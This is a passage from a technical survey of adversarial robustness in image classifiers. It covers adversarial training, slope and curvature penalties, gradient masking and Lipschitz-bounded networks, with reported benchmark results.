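Goodfellow and colleagues trained deep networks on the average of two losses, one for the clean image and one for the same image perturbed by the fast gradient sign method with $\epsilon = 0.25$. On MNIST, this reduced a maxout network's error under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still high, at 81.4%, down from 97.6%.

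Networks trained on inputs with random noise of the same size still had high error under attack. The error was 86.2% when the noise randomly added or subtracted 0.25 at every pixel, and 90.4% when it was drawn uniformly from between −0.25 and 0.25. Random changes mostly cancel out in a dot product, so they rarely produce difficult training examples.

Adversarial training also improved accuracy on clean digits. It first reduced the test error from 0.94% to 0.84%. When the network was enlarged from 240 to 1,600 units per layer, ordinary training overfitted slightly and gave a test error of 1.14%, while adversarial training gave 0.78%, averaged over five runs. Goodfellow and colleagues decided how long to train by watching the error on attacked validation digits, since the error on clean ones had stopped changing.

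The reduction to 17.9% is weak evidence of robustness to other attacks, because the test used the same single-step method as the training. The new network misclassified 19.6% of inputs perturbed for the original network, so some of the protection carried over, but those perturbations also came from a single step.

### What several steps changed

Training with the fast gradient sign method assumes that the loss is nearly linear within the perturbation limit. Mądry and colleagues found that this assumption can fail when the limit is large. In that case, networks trained on single-step perturbations became robust to that narrow set of inputs but had no resistance to projected gradient descent. When the limit was small, the single step often found nearly the same perturbations as the longer search, so it was a reasonable substitute.

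A deep network's loss can have many local maxima around an image, so the longer search might have stopped at one where the loss was relatively low. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The searches ended at many different places, but the loss was nearly the same at all of them. The researchers concluded that an attacker who uses only gradients is unlikely to find anything much worse. This does not rule out rare, isolated points with a far higher loss.

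On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, a network trained on worst-case inputs classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested, which ran 100 steps from 20 starting points. A normally trained network had 99.2% accuracy on clean digits and 6.4% under even a single-step attack. On CIFAR-10, a network trained using seven-step searches for worst-case inputs, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, had 87.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training. Its accuracy under a 20-step attack was 45.8%.

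Network size mattered more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. The smallest MNIST networks could learn to recognise digits with ordinary training, but with adversarial training they gave every image the same label. A decision boundary that stays some distance away from every training image has to bend more than one that only separates the digits, and a small network may be unable to represent it. Larger networks had lower loss on perturbed images.

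### What it costs

Each step of the inner search requires another forward and backward pass through the network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, report that a training step with a ten-step search takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cite a range of 3 to 30 times for training as a whole.

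Much of this computation is avoidable. Wang and colleagues trained an ImageNet model mostly on half-width images with a single-step search, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step search. Using three steps in both phases doubled the computation in the first phase and left robust accuracy at 52.5%. Using full-size images in both phases quadrupled the first phase's computation and raised robust accuracy to 54.5%.

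Adversarial training also needs more data, as a linear model shows. Suppose each example has 10,000 inputs, each with a mean of $+1$ or $-1$ and random noise with a standard deviation of 5. The other class has the same means with the signs reversed. A classifier that uses a single labelled example as its weight vector gets more than 99.9% of new examples right, with a typical score of 10,000. But the noise in that example raises the L1 norm of the weights to about 40,700, so an attacker who can change each input by 0.5 can lower the score by about 20,000, which flips nearly every answer. Averaging 25 examples removes most of the noise from the weights. The attacker can then lower the score by only about 5,800, and nearly every answer stays correct.

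Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that in such a model, one example is enough for high clean accuracy, but any learning algorithm needs more examples for robustness, and that number grows roughly with the square root of the number of input dimensions.

In experiments on photographs, the amount of training data also strongly affects robustness. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers now add millions of synthetic ones from image generators. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images in adversarial training. Without synthetic images, their transformer had an accuracy of 77.2% on clean images and 56.9% under a 40-step attack. With 90% synthetic images, its accuracy rose to 94.4% on clean images and 73.8% under attack.

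Even with enough data and computing power, the worst-case objective is harder to minimise than the ordinary loss. A small change in the weights can make a different perturbation the worst one, which makes the gradient jump. In the logistic formula, this happens whenever a weight passes through zero, where the slope of $|w_i|$ switches between −1 and 1. Chen Liu and colleagues reported in 2020 that allowing larger perturbations makes the loss surface of deep networks more sharply curved and its gradients less consistent. They also found that training with a large perturbation limit can get stuck near its random starting point, and that increasing the limit gradually helped.

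Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter found in 2020 that single-step training from a random starting point can work nearly as well as multi-step training, but sometimes fails suddenly later on. Within one pass through the data, accuracy against projected gradient descent, a multi-step attack, drops to about zero, while accuracy against the single-step attack stays high. The network has become so nonlinear near the images that one long step misses the nearby inputs that the network misclassifies.

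The same three researchers described a slower failure of multi-step training. Robust accuracy on test images usually peaks soon after the first reduction in the learning rate, then declines while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Stopping training at the peak improved robust accuracy on test images about as much as most of the improved methods published up to then.

The choice of optimiser can also matter a great deal. Wu and colleagues' transformer reached only 75.1% clean accuracy with stochastic gradient descent, but 94.4% with Lion, a sign-based optimiser. For a wide residual network, the two optimisers gave almost identical results. The better-suited optimiser helped train a more stable transformer, as the 2014 conjecture would suggest, but transformers also tend to do poorly with plain stochastic gradient descent in ordinary training.

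### Large steps

Most theory of adversarial training assumes tiny step sizes, which engineers rarely use. Feng and Paudice studied logistic regression with any constant step size, on data that a linear classifier can separate even after the worst perturbation. They proved that gradient descent still approaches the direction that maximises the smallest score under attack for a given Euclidean norm of the weights. Ordinary training approaches a different direction, which maximises the smallest score on the unperturbed examples.

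Convergence to the robust direction is very slow. After $t$ steps, the remaining error is at most of order $\ln \ln t / \ln t$, and in one example with two inputs it approaches exactly that ratio. The ratio is about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion.

Large steps also lose an advantage in adversarial training. In ordinary logistic regression, the loss may rise and fall at first, but after some point it only falls. With a suitable large step size, it shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/T^2$ over $T$ steps, instead of the usual $1/T$. Feng and Paudice proved that adversarial training has no such guarantee for every data set. For any sufficiently large $T$, there is a data set on which the loss after $T$ steps stays above a fixed constant, whatever the step size. If training continues forever, the loss goes up infinitely often.

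The data set contains a single example, with one useful feature and a huge number of features smaller than the attack limit. The weights on the small features should be zero. Gradient descent repeatedly overshoots zero on each of these weights, and the tiny errors add up in $\|w\|_1$, much as small pixel changes add up in a dot product. A very small step size avoids large overshoots but makes too little progress in $T$ steps.

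This worst-case example is extreme, since it needs 1.6 billion inputs for 100 steps and an attack limit of 1. On any fixed data set that meets the separation condition, the loss does eventually fall roughly in proportion to $1/t$.

Feng and Paudice also trained four types of network on CIFAR-10 and measured sharpness, the largest rate at which the gradient for the weights changes as the weights move. In ordinary training with step size $\eta$, sharpness rises to about $2/\eta$ and stays near it. If sharpness were above that value on a simple bowl-shaped loss, each step would overshoot by more than the last. In adversarial training, sharpness rose at first and then tended to fall. When they replaced the attacks with random perturbations, sharpness followed the ordinary pattern, so the changing inputs alone do not explain the decline. The decline contrasts with Liu and colleagues' finding that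 large attack limits lead to sharper solutions, but Feng and Paudice used the whole training set at every step, which is almost never done in practice.

### How far scaling has gone

The standard test is now AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. With changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy before Bartoldson and colleagues' study was 71.07%. They trained many wide residual networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data, then fitted a formula for the loss. For synthetic images as good as real ones, it is

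$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink with scale, but $E$ remains however large the model and the data set are.

According to the fit, earlier record models were too large for the computation spent on them. A network with fewer than a third of the weights scored about one percentage point higher than the previous leading method, using the same amount of training computation. A larger run reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. But the fit also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the largest training run in the study.

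They then looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify them, and the researchers judged that 727 no longer showed the labelled object clearly. Some of these had become convincing pictures of another class. Assuming people can classify every attacked image that the network gets right, their average accuracy over the whole attacked test set would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%. The estimate of human accuracy is weak because it relies on three raters from the research team, but the altered images show that changes within the 8/255 limit can obscure the labelled object.

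Progress on CIFAR-10 since then has been small. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised the record to 75.28% without retraining. It modifies an adversarially trained network to suppress small variations of its features around their averages, which removes much of a perturbation's effect and lowers accuracy only slightly. Wu and colleagues' largest transformer reached 74.97%, with a higher clean accuracy of 95.76%.

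*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still listed 75.28% as the highest CIFAR-10 result on the RobustBench leaderboard in July 2026. The leaderboard's highest ImageNet result, also from Amini and colleagues, was 62.12% under changes of up to 4/255. The leaderboard's newest model dates from 2024, and it leaves out some stronger ImageNet results. Wang and colleagues had reached 71.0% with a billion-weight transformer trained on about a billion images. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, reported 71.54%. They also saw the loss oscillate during training, which led to overfitting.

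Some of the CIFAR-10 gains may reflect the test set rather than robustness in general. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) reports that synthetic data helps most on the test images that most resemble it. Training on only the 1% or so of synthetic images most similar to the test images gave robustness comparable to training on the full set.

### The loss of clean accuracy

Bunzel compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with normally trained models of the same or a similar architecture. Models trained to resist maximum-norm attacks had lower clean accuracy, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. The most robust CIFAR-10 model had 93.6% clean accuracy, 5.9 points below the best normally trained model. About half the comparisons use a similar architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. Many robust models also trained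 on extra data that their normally trained counterparts lacked, so robustness itself may reduce clean accuracy by more than these averages.

The two normally distributed features from the earlier illustration of Ilyas and colleagues' account show how such a loss can be unavoidable. Feature B predicts the class better than feature A, but its means are only ±0.1. If an attacker can change each feature by 0.2, each unit of weight on B adds 0.1 to the average score but lets the attacker subtract 0.2, so adversarial logistic regression sets B's weight to zero.

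| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best for clean data (A and B) | 98.7% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained (A only) | 84% | 79% |

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that no classifier can avoid the trade-off in a similar problem, where one input matches the label 95% of the time and many others are each only weakly correlated with it. Any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under an attack that can reverse the weakly correlated inputs.

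Researchers disagree about whether making a classifier of photographs resistant to attack must reduce its accuracy. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that images of different classes in common data sets, including CIFAR-10, are further apart than twice the usual limit on how much an attack may change an image. So a function exists that classifies all those images correctly and is constant within the limit around each. On this view, accuracy falls because training methods fail to find such a function. But this does not show that anyone could learn one from a finite training set and have it work on new images.

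The images that changed class in Bartoldson and colleagues' study complicate this argument. If a perturbation within the limit makes people see an image of a horse as a deer, a classifier that still labels it "horse" is robust by the usual definition, but its label differs from theirs. Tianyu Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes partly from this definition, which requires the same label throughout the neighbourhood of an image, and that a better definition could reconcile the two.

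Current evidence suggests that the trade-off is partly avoidable. More synthetic data raised both clean and robust accuracy in Wu and colleagues' experiments, and adversarial training improved clean accuracy in the 2014 experiment on MNIST. But no model in Bunzel's comparison matched the best ordinary model on clean images.

### Confidence far from the data

Adversarial training trains the network only on inputs within a small distance of the training examples, and nothing in its objective lowers confidence further away. An adversarially trained ReLU network is still piecewise linear, so Hein and colleagues' theorem about inputs far from the data also applies to it.

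In a linear model, adversarial training can even increase overconfidence away from the training data. Suppose the model has no constant term and is trained on a single positive example at $x = 1$, which an attack can shift by up to 0.5. Ordinary training needs a weight of 5 to give the example a score of 5. Adversarial training needs a weight of 10 to give it the same score under attack, because the worst-case input is $x = 0.5$. The adversarially trained model is therefore more confident at every input except zero. At $x = 0.2$, its confidence is 88% instead of 73%.

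Deep networks can respond weakly near the data without responding weakly everywhere. *Adversarial Training with Synthesized Data* reports that adversarial training makes predictions less overconfident. Salvatore and colleagues found that noise has to change more before a robust network confidently assigns it to a class. Both results suggest that adversarial training can delay high confidence on unfamiliar inputs, but neither implies that confidence stays limited as inputs move further from the data.

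## Penalising slope and curvature around the training points

Adversarial training searches the neighbourhood of each training example for the input with the highest loss. A cheaper approach is to measure how quickly the loss changes around the example and add that rate to the training objective as a penalty. For a small change $\delta$ to an input $x$, the loss $\ell$ is approximately

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac12\, \delta^\top H\, \delta .$$

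Here $g$ is the input gradient, and the Hessian matrix $H$ describes how the gradient changes as the input moves. Doubling $\delta$ doubles the slope term $g^\top\delta$ but quadruples the curvature term $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, so curvature matters more for larger attacks.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, used this expansion to estimate how far an attacker has to move an input. Suppose the prediction changes once the loss has risen by $c$, and let $\nu$ be the largest curvature in any direction. If the expansion is accurate, the change must have a Euclidean norm of at least

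$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}} - 1\right).$$

With $\|g\| = 1$ and $c = 1$, this distance is 1 when the curvature is negligible and 0.5 when $\nu = 4$. Cutting the slope to 0.1 raises the distance to 10 if there is no curvature, but only to 0.68 if $\nu$ stays at 4. A penalty on slope alone can therefore leave an input easy to attack.

### Contractive networks

In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) first trained an autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input, to restore attacked MNIST digits to the originals before classification. It corrected at least 90% of the errors. But when they attacked the autoencoder and classifier as one network, even smaller perturbations caused errors. They concluded that the problem came more from the training procedure and objective than from the network's layout.

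They therefore proposed adding a slope penalty to the loss:

$$\ell(x) + \lambda \left\|\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}\right\| ,$$

where $y$ is the network's output and the norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared slopes. This was expensive to compute, so they penalised the slope of each layer's output with respect to the previous layer's output instead. If every layer responds weakly, so does the whole network. The shortcut is stricter than necessary, because a network can be stable even if one layer amplifies a signal that later layers ignore. Gu and Rigazio acknowledged that it limits what the network can represent.

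The gains were small. The average distortion needed to fool a fully connected network with two layers of 100 units rose from 0.084 to 0.107, while its error on clean digits rose from 1.8% to 2.3%. For a convolutional network, the distortion rose from 0.095 to 0.106. Attacks without a fixed size limit still succeeded on every digit.

### A cheap measure of curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised curvature instead, in a method they called CURE. For a CIFAR-10 image, $H$ has more than nine million entries, but its effect on a single direction $z$ requires only two gradients:

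$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla \ell(x + hz) - \nabla \ell(x)}{h}.$$

Averaging $\|Hz\|^2$ over random directions would measure the total curvature, but it would take many gradient computations per image. The researchers found that only a few directions were strongly curved and that the input gradient pointed roughly along the most curved one. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the average cosine between the two was 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. They therefore used one direction per image, the signs of the input gradient scaled to length 1, and penalised

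$$\|\nabla \ell(x + hz) - \nabla \ell(x)\|^2 .$$

The step $h$ has to be large enough to cross into other linear regions, because a ReLU network's logits have no curvature inside a single region, even if their slopes change sharply at the border.

The penalty needs two backward passes through the network, whereas the inner search of adversarial training typically needs about ten. After 20 epochs with the penalty, a wide residual network had 41.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step attack with changes of up to 8/255, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training. For the smaller ResNet-18, accuracy was 36.3% with the penalty and 43.7% with adversarial training.

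### Penalising departures from the tangent

CURE compares gradients at only two points. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, looked for the point within the attack limit where the tangent predicts the loss worst:

$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^\top \nabla \ell(x)\right| .$$

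No allowed perturbation can change the loss by more than the change the tangent predicts plus $\gamma$. Qin and colleagues therefore penalised both parts:

$$\ell(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\epsilon, x) + \mu\left|\delta_*^\top \nabla \ell(x)\right| ,$$

where $\delta_*$ is the perturbation at which the tangent is furthest off. Finding it takes a search, but two steps were enough on ImageNet, compared with 30 for the adversarial training they used as a baseline.

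Under a strong attack with changes of up to 4/255, their ImageNet network kept 47.0% accuracy, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 72.7% instead of 69.2%, and training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same number of processors. The accuracy under attack was a record in 2019, but adversarial training with much more data has since passed 71% at the same limit.

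The advantage did not extend to large perturbations. At 16/255, both methods had about 6% robust accuracy, and the penalty reduced clean accuracy far more. On CIFAR-10, the penalty achieved 52.8% robust accuracy at 8/255 under the strongest attack tested, compared with 49.8% for adversarial training, though the penalty's search took 15 steps there.

Dropping the slope term and penalising only $\gamma$ still gave 41.3% on ImageNet. This works because the cross-entropy loss is curved even when the logits are linear in the input, so penalising the loss's curvature also penalises steep logits. In a two-class model whose logit changes at a rate $a$, the loss has a slope of size $a(1-p)$ and a curvature of $a^2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class. At $p = 0.9$, increasing $a$ from 1 to 10 raises the slope from 0.1 to 1 and the curvature from 0.09 to 9.

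### Two meanings of "too linear"

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear, yet these penalties improve robustness by making the loss more linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noted this conflict and found that adversarial training also makes the loss more linear. With changes of up to 4/255, an ordinary ResNet-18 had 38.0% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method and 0.2% under a 20-step attack. After brief training on adversarial examples, it had 61.0% and 56.9%, so the single-step attack, which relies on the loss being roughly linear, had become almost as effective as the 20-step one.

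The conflict comes from treating steepness and straightness as the same property. Suppose a classifier is right as long as its score is positive, and an attacker can change the input by an amount $t$. Compare two possible scores:

$$s_1(t) = 1 + 20t, \qquad s_2(t) = 1 + 0.5t .$$

Both functions are exactly linear. The first reaches zero at $t = -0.05$ and the second at $t = -2$. An attacker limited to changes of 0.1 can lower the first score to −1, but the second only to 0.95. The dot-product argument explains how a large number of small weights can make a network as steep as the first function, but it does not imply that a linear function with a small slope is fragile.

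The two papers also applied "linear" to different quantities. The 2014 argument is about the logits, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the loss. A loss can become less curved because the logits have become less steep, even if the logits were already straight, as in the example with rates of 10 and 1.

*How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026) tested image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. It measured how far an image could move in random directions before the features departed from the tangent's prediction by more than 10%. In seven ordinary encoders, the median distance was between 0.05 and 0.31 grey levels, where one grey level is 1/255 of the pixel range. Adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 had almost the same distance as the ordinary one, between 0.20 and 0.23 grey levels, but the average squared slope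 fell by a factor of about 1,700 as the training perturbations grew. By this measure, adversarial training made the features less steep without making them straight over a longer distance.

In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) measured the loss of ImageNet transformers and found a real increase in straightness with adversarial training. The ratio of curvature to slope averaged about 10,000 in the ordinary network and about 2 in the adversarially trained one. The two results are compatible because Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured curvature in the most curved direction of the loss, while Szymkowiak and colleagues averaged the response of the features over random directions. Both groups found much gentler slopes in the robust networks.

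These results are also consistent with the 2014 call for models that are both more nonlinear and more stable, since a classifier can have small slope and curvature around each training point and still be nonlinear between them.

### Hidden gradients

Strong curvature can make a network look robust without making it so. Consider a third score:

$$s_3(t) = \cos(10\pi t).$$

At $t = 0$, the score is 1 and the slope is zero, so a slope penalty there is also zero, and an attacker who follows the gradient has no direction in which to start. Yet the score reaches zero at $t = 0.05$, the same distance as for the steep linear function. Researchers call this gradient masking or gradient obfuscation. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined the defences presented at one conference and found that most relied on it and could be broken.

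Qin and colleagues found that adversarial training produced this kind of curvature when the inner search was too short. CIFAR-10 networks trained with one- or two-step searches classified about 84% of clean images correctly but none under the strongest attack. Their loss departed from its tangent by around 10, compared with about 0.1 for networks trained with four or more steps, which kept about 46% accuracy under attack. With the linearity penalty, a two-step search was enough to reach 44.5% accuracy under attack.

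The gradient of the loss can also vanish without strong curvature. Suppose the correct class's logit leads by 4 in a two-class model, and an attack reduces this lead by 10 per unit of distance. The prediction flips at a distance of 0.4, and the slope of the loss at the starting point is 0.18. Multiplying all the logits by 10 leaves the flip at 0.4 but shrinks the slope to about $4 \times 10^{-16}$. A network could therefore reduce a penalty on this slope by becoming more confident, without becoming more stable. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues similarly warned that small gradients can create a false sense of robustness.

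Tests of these penalties therefore need attacks that do not depend on the gradient at the original image. Against the CURE network, a gradient-free attack left 44.5% accuracy and a 100-step gradient attack left 41.1%, so the gradients were evidently still useful to an attacker. When Qin and colleagues switched from a weaker attack to their strongest one on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 56.4% to 52.8% for the linearity penalty and from 57.9% to 49.8% for adversarial training. The weaker attack alone would have wrongly made adversarial training look more robust.

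### Why slope penalties failed with ReLUs

Until recently, slope penalties did much worse than adversarial training on large image collections. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced much of the difference to the ReLU. They used a simple objective,

$$\lambda_1\, \ell(x) + \lambda_2\, \epsilon\, \|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_1 ,$$

up to a constant that adjusts for the scale of the pixels. The penalty is proportional to the rise in the loss that the fast gradient sign method would cause if the loss were linear. Training computes the input gradient with one backward pass, then runs backward through that computation to find how the weights affect it.

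One experiment tested the effect of the activation function by replacing the ReLUs in a pretrained ResNet-50 with smooth versions, GELU and SiLU, and training each network in two ways on ImageNet. The networks were then tested against AutoAttack, with input changes of up to 4/255.

| Units | Slope penalty: clean / attacked | Adversarial training: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% / 6.8% | 59.5% / 31.6% |
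| GELU | 60.3% / 30.0% | 59.3% / 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% / 30.6% | 60.6% / 33.4% |

In a ReLU network, the slope of a logit with respect to the input jumps whenever a change in the weights switches a unit on or off. The derivative of the penalty doesn't account for these jumps, so a gradient descent step can make the network much worse. The kink in the ReLU causes the jumps but does little harm in ordinary training. ReLUs can therefore make a stability penalty hard to minimise even though they make the usual loss easier to minimise.

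This is the kind of trade-off described in 2014, but replacing the ReLU with a smooth unit largely removed it. Even in smooth networks, training collapsed with non-adaptive optimisers or a high initial learning rate. Ma and colleagues had found that adaptive optimisers gave less stable networks under the ordinary loss, but here an adaptive optimiser was necessary to train a stable one.

### How close the penalties come

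Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues got their best results with a Swin transformer, which already uses smooth units. On ImageNet, the slope penalty gave 51.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training with a three-step search. Clean accuracy was slightly higher with the penalty (77.8% against 77.2%), and each batch took 63% as long. The gap in robust accuracy narrowed to 1.2 percentage points at 2/255 and 0.4 at 1/255, although the adversarially trained network had been trained for 4/255 and might have done better if trained for a smaller limit. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 39.6% at 8/255 with the penalty and 42.1% with adversarial training.

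The remaining gap is consistent with the expansion of the loss, because a penalty at one point does not control the slope and curvature several grey levels away. At the original images, the two Swin networks had almost the same average slope and curvature, but along the path of an attack both quantities rose faster in the network trained with the penalty and without perturbed images.

Robustness also depends on properties of the slope other than its size. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did not penalise the slope's size, but trained the gradients of the logits to follow the edges in each image. This gave 35.0% robust accuracy, compared with zero for ordinary training.

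Other researchers have combined linearity penalties with single-step adversarial training, which can collapse suddenly because of hidden gradients. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, proposed GradAlign, which penalises differences in direction between gradients at nearby points. It ignores the size of the gradients, so it would not penalise the steep function $s_1$, and only the adversarial examples push the network towards gentler slopes. GradAlign prevented the collapse and narrowed the gap between single-step training and training with a ten-step search.

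A later penalty, ELLE, avoids computing gradients of gradients. As *SORA* (2026) describes it, ELLE picks two random points near an image and a third on the line between them, then penalises the squared difference between the loss at the third point and the value given by linear interpolation between the losses at the first two. Computing the penalty takes three forward passes.

Such penalties may not be necessary to prevent a collapse. Sivashankar (2021), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, found in experiments with a simple network that high local linearity might be sufficient but was not required. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 49.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack by changing the shape of the single step, using 1.42 times the compute of basic single-step training. This result makes single-step training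 a strong competitor to penalties that don't use adversarial examples.

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, also did without the input gradient. They used the weights and the pattern of active units to calculate a few directions in which a ReLU network is especially sensitive, then penalised its response along them. On MNIST, for perturbations of up to 1.2% of the image's Euclidean norm, this matched adversarial training with a 40-step search and took less than an eighth of the computation. It matched a three-step search up to 2%, but did worse beyond that. They did not test it on photographs.

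Moderate curvature in the units themselves can work better than the least possible. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained networks with smooth units whose maximum second derivative they could adjust. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 peaked when this maximum was between 4 and 10. It is 0.5 for the standard SiLU and effectively infinite at a ReLU's kink. Yu and colleagues argued that too little curvature in the units limits what the network can represent, while too much makes the loss change sharply as the weights move. They ran each setting only once, but the same range was best for two architectures and three training methods.

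## Networks with a guaranteed limit on sensitivity

Adversarial training and slope penalties make networks more stable near the training examples, but researchers can test that stability only against the attacks they know. A Lipschitz bound lets them prove stability against every perturbation up to a certain size. The bound is a number $L$ such that the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input. For example, if the top two logits differ by 2, and the gap between any two logits changes by at most 10 per unit of input, then no perturbation smaller than $2/10 = 0.2$ can change the answer.

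Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the general form. If the whole list of logits has a Lipschitz bound of $L$ in the Euclidean norm, the gap between two logits can change by up to $\sqrt2\,L$ per unit, because one can rise while the other falls. The answer is therefore stable within a radius of

$$r(x) = \frac{z_{\text{top}} - z_{\text{second}}}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

Once $L$ is known, computing this radius takes one ordinary pass through the network. Checking a ReLU network exactly, without such a bound, can take time that grows exponentially with its size.

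A large gap between logits does not by itself show that a prediction is stable. On one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary 56-layer network had a gap of 10.2, but the gap fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A network with a known bound on its sensitivity was guaranteed to keep its prediction within a radius of about 0.24 around the same image.

The guarantee covers only stability, so a confidently wrong answer can have a large certified radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right with a guarantee that its answer won't change within a given radius. No attack within that radius can push accuracy below this figure. The limit on sensitivity also slows the growth of confidence away from the data, but does not stop it.

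### Bounds multiply across layers

If one layer can stretch a change threefold and the next fivefold, the two together can stretch it at most fifteenfold. In general,

$$L \le L_1 \times L_2 \times \dots \times L_K .$$

For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, the factor is the spectral norm of $W$, which is the most that $W$ can stretch any vector. A ReLU never moves two values further apart, so its factor is 1. Ten layers, each with a spectral norm of 2, give a bound of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

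The product of the layers' spectral norms can be far above the network's true sensitivity, because it is calculated as if each layer stretched most in the same direction as the previous one. Suppose one layer lengthens horizontal changes tenfold and shortens vertical ones tenfold, and the next does the reverse. Both have a spectral norm of 10, so the bound is 100, but together they leave every input unchanged.

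Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they preserve the length of every vector, so a stack of them has a tight bound of 1. Parseval networks, from 2017, add the penalty $\|W^\top W - I\|^2$ to the loss, which brings the weight matrices close to orthogonal, but without a guarantee. Other networks compute $W$ from unrestricted parameters $\theta$ with a formula whose result is always orthogonal, such as $W = \exp(\theta - \theta^\top)$, and gradient descent adjusts $\theta$ as usual. A third approach changes the optimiser so that each step moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

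ReLUs are a poor fit for these networks because a stack of constrained ReLU layers cannot represent even the absolute value function without weakening the gradient. Many designers instead use units that preserve length, such as the absolute value or a unit that sorts its inputs. Residual connections also help. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that residual ReLU networks with a bound of 1 can approximate any single-output function with the same bound on any closed and bounded set of inputs.

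A low sensitivity bound $L$ is useless if the gaps between logits are tiny, so the loss must reward wide gaps. One choice is $\max(0,\ \sqrt2\,L\,\epsilon - \text{gap})$, where the gap is the correct logit minus the highest other logit. This loss is zero only when the bound guarantees the correct answer within a radius of $\epsilon$ around the input.

The guarantee also depends on the software that computes it. A common algorithm for estimating spectral norms approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes $L$ too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a 2025 study that found exploitable errors of this general kind in a published certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius where attacks succeeded.

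### A transformer with a known bound

Standard transformers have no finite Lipschitz bound. Their attention layers average the input vectors using weights computed from products of those vectors, so the output can change faster and faster as the inputs grow.

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) removed layer norm, shrank the products inside attention, and replaced each residual sum with a weighted average of the layer's input and output to make a bound on sensitivity possible. They also limited the rescaled spectral norm of each weight matrix after every training step. They trained models with 145 million parameters on internet text and measured how often each model predicted the next piece of text correctly.

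| Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Training text (billion tokens) | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 | 39.5% | 160 |
| None (standard baseline) | None | 0.7 | 39.4% | 148,480 |

Taken at face value, the trade-off is very steep. A bound of 10 reduced accuracy by almost half, and the model that matched the baseline had an extremely large bound and needed four times as much text.

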